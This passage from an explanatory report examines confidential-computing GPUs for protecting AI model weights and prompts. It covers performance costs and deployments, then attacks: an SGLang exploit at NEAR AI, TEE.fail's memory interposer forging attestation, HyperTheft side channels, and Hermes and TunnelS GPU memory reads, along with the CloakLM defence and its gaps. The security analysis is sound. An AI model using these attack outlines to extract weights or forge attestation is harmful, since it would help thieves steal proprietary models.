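The average loss across NVIDIA's 14 test settings was small, at 3.9 percent, but only 2 settings reached the 98 percent of normal performance that NVIDIA advertises. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, and the other two groups work for companies that sell confidential inference, so all three have an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable.

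Most of the difference comes from the software. The GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed, and Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of the normal rate. Communication with the CPU is slower, because the GPU can't read the CPU's encrypted memory directly. Every command and piece of data has to pass through a shared staging area, where one side encrypts it and the other decrypts it.

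Verma and Drean found that starting one GPU operation on a B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 normally. If a token needed 1,000 separate operations, the extra time would add up to almost 19 milliseconds. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of operations once and replaying it with a single command.

A second delay comes when the CPU copies the newly chosen token from the GPU. This copy normally runs in the background while the CPU prepares the next step, but in confidential mode the CPU may have to wait for it. Adapted versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM move the copy to a separate thread so the main program can continue. When many users send requests at once, the GPU has more arithmetic to do in each step, so these delays matter less.

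When GPUs share a model, each data exchange between them also has a fixed delay of about 10 to 15 microseconds. The delay is nearly the same on Hopper as on Blackwell, even though Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, so encryption probably isn't the main cause.

Loading a model involves copying its weights from the CPU to the GPU, which takes much longer in confidential mode. Verma and Drean measured top transfer rates of 55.7 GB per second in normal mode and 15 GB per second in confidential mode. At those rates, loading a terabyte of weights would take 67 seconds instead of 18. Yin and Wang measured a much larger slowdown, by a factor of 34. The delay may not matter to owners who rarely restart their servers, but it would matter to a service that often adds machines to meet demand.

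Fine-tuning slows down too. Verma and Drean measured 18 to 21 percent lower throughput when they trained all the weights, and 30 to 32 percent when they trained small additions with LoRA. With LoRA, the GPU does less arithmetic in each step but requires nearly as much coordination.

These measurements do not test the security of the boundary. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers seven models on eight B200s, explicitly assumes that the security guarantee holds. It also leaves out the time needed for attestation and for starting the confidential virtual machine.

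### Protecting weights or prompts

Confidential GPUs can keep weights secret from the hardware provider or keep prompts secret from the company running the service. The owner of the weights checks the machine before releasing the model key, and a user who wants to protect a prompt checks it before sending the prompt. A service that protects only prompts can use publicly available weights or leave private weights readable to its own staff.

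NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run proprietary models on their own hardware. The owner delivers an encrypted model, and Kubernetes, the customer's ordinary management software, starts it inside a small confidential virtual machine. A key service releases the model key after attestation. The customer doesn't see the weights, and the owner doesn't see the prompts or answers.

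Confidential Bare Metal gives the model's owner more control by letting them manage the software on the whole machine, without the provider's virtualization layer underneath. NVIDIA launched it on 21 October 2026 for developers of advanced models who use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says the provider is outside the trusted boundary. The launch also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and to eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors. Google Cloud is adding support on its GB300 machines, and the AI company Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service.

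NVIDIA lists two projects explicitly meant to protect weights. Deepgram and Fortanix use confidential GPUs for voice models on customers' premises, and Dell and SpaceXAI use them for proprietary models on Dell's systems.

Most of the better-known deployments focus on protecting prompts. Apple is extending its Private Cloud Compute service to NVIDIA GPUs at Google, and NVIDIA says that even the system's builders can't see users' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere designed Model Vault to keep customers' data from both Cohere and cloud providers. Google's Gemini models can run on customers' own Blackwell GPUs, in a preview that NVIDIA presents as a way to protect prompts and fine-tuning data. Google presumably also wants to keep its weights from those customers.

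Anthropic has published research on confidential inference in trusted virtual machines. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists this research and an OpenAI white paper as earlier work towards private inference (services that protect prompts). OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service. These announcements show that large companies find the hardware practical, but a system that hides prompts doesn't necessarily hide weights from the provider.

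### Flaws in the approved software

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Siddique points out that if the owner approves a program with a function for exporting weights, the program still has that function inside the enclave. NVIDIA likewise says that its confidential containers don't protect against application vulnerabilities.

Two private-inference services had such problems in November 2026, according to Miller. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in SGLang, the program that served the models inside the enclave. SGLang's function for updating weights can turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR AI hadn't set the password meant to protect it. The attacker reached one of SGLang's administrative functions through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy. Outside reviewers had noticed the missing password in August, but not the other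 steps of the attack.

Someone who can run code inside an enclave can probably read decrypted weights there. WCM's checks wouldn't have prevented this, because the vulnerable program could have been the one the owner approved.

At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. The attacker also had to break into a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. A key service could prevent this kind of mistake by refusing to release a model key without genuine attestation.

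### Physical attacks and forged reports

A provider can also attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented *TEE.fail*, an attack on Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory. They placed a device between a memory module and its slot to observe all the memory traffic. The device cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such equipment. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack.

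The processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. An observer can recognize these repetitions and, for data with few possible values, work out which encrypted value stands for which original. The researchers used this weakness to extract keys, including the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

A dishonest provider that has an attestation key can sign a false report and get the model key on an unprotected machine. Researchers showed that this attack works against confidential GPUs by running GPU programs without protection while passing attestation. They didn't have to break the GPU, because NVIDIA's system relied on the CPU's confidential virtual machine.

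Two related attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek. Intel (2025) had already ruled such physical attacks out of scope, and it kept that position after *TEE.fail*. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

This exclusion matters more for weight secrecy than for many other uses of enclaves because the suspected attacker is the provider, which owns the machine, has access to its memory slots and usually controls the host's operating system. An employee or intruder could also exploit this access without the company's approval, as with collusion between PUMA's servers.

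If the key service accepts any genuine chip, the attacker can use an attestation key from a machine in another country, without access to the machine that serves the model. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting only chips it has registered, but a provider could still extract the key from a registered machine. The owner can also revoke a stolen key if it discovers the theft.

One technique in *TEE.fail* worked on both Intel's and AMD's processors, which also weakens the idea, raised in connection with PUMA, of splitting the weights among enclaves from different chip vendors. An attacker would still need physical access to more than one machine. The attack came a year before Confidential Bare Metal, so it doesn't show whether that mode has the same weakness.

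### Side channels

Some attacks work without added hardware by using a side channel, which reveals secrets through a computation's side effects, such as how long it takes or how its encrypted memory changes. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of enclave attacks includes HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 by observing encrypted memory. The attack didn't need to decrypt the memory, because the pattern of changes revealed enough about the weights.

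AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops software on the host from reading an enclave's encrypted memory. *TEE.fail* bypasses this by reading the encrypted data from the wires. A confidential GPU reduces the opportunity for attacks like HyperTheft, because the weights are in the GPU's memory most of the time. The weights and the model key may still pass through the CPU's memory during loading.

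The same timeline lists several other attacks on the processors that confidential GPUs depend on. CacheWarp attacked AMD's confidential virtual machines through software in 2023, and TDXdown and Heckler attacked Intel's in 2024. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors accepted malicious versions of microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, and a key service can then withhold keys from machines that haven't installed them.

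### Reading the GPU's memory

Other attacks take weights from GPUs without involving attestation. Jain and colleagues describe two of them.

The Hermes attack uses a physical device to read traffic on the PCIe link and reconstructs a neural network exactly from the data sent to the GPU. Confidential mode blocks the attack by encrypting this traffic.

TunnelS reads GPU memory through a modified driver on another machine, using PCIe capacity that the model leaves idle. Jain and colleagues report that extracting 48 GB this way takes about 45 seconds. Confidential mode is designed to block such reads, but the weights are still stored in HBM as plaintext. Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probes or a firmware flaw could expose the weights even on a confidential GPU, though neither TunnelS nor Hermes demonstrates this.

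### CloakLM

CloakLM is meant to make stolen memory contents harder to use. Serving software normally puts each weight matrix in one continuous stretch of GPU memory and loads the layers in order, so a thief can easily see which data belongs together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages across the memory. The GPU's address table still points to the right pages, so the model's calculations don't change. CloakLM also fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data.

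With CloakLM, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's address ranges stored in adjacent physical pages fell from 91 to 2 percent. Jain and colleagues then tried to reconstruct models from memory dumps by grouping neighbouring pages and trying different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. This recovered up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but failed in the same time on even a 64 MB model when CloakLM was used.

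In a simulation of a small image classifier's PCIe traffic, the Hermes attack recovered the unprotected classifier exactly. Shuffling the layers reduced the recovered model's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

CloakLM scatters the pages in about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and repeating this every 1,000 to 1,500 inference steps caused no noticeable slowdown. The extra PCIe traffic lengthens loading by 9 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter model. CloakLM also raises the time needed to extract 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short compared with the months a server runs.

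Because CloakLM trusts the host machine, Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the address table, which gives the order of the pages. GPUs often keep such tables in their own memory, so a complete dump of GPU memory might contain both the table and the weights.

The reconstruction test has the same weakness as STIP's argument from the number of permutations, because it tries complete arrangements instead of identifying pages one at a time. In 16-bit format, Llama 3.1 8B fills about 7,700 pages of roughly a million weights each. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, an attacker could put most of the pages back in order by comparing each one with the public weights. This would take at most about 59 million comparisons, and each would probably need only a small sample of the page.

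Jain and colleagues aim to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model. Their test was an eight-hour search that didn't use a public base model, so it doesn't show that CloakLM achieves this for fine-tuned models. CloakLM may be more useful for a model trained from scratch, but an attacker could still look for statistical links between pages from the same matrix, which the test didn't try.
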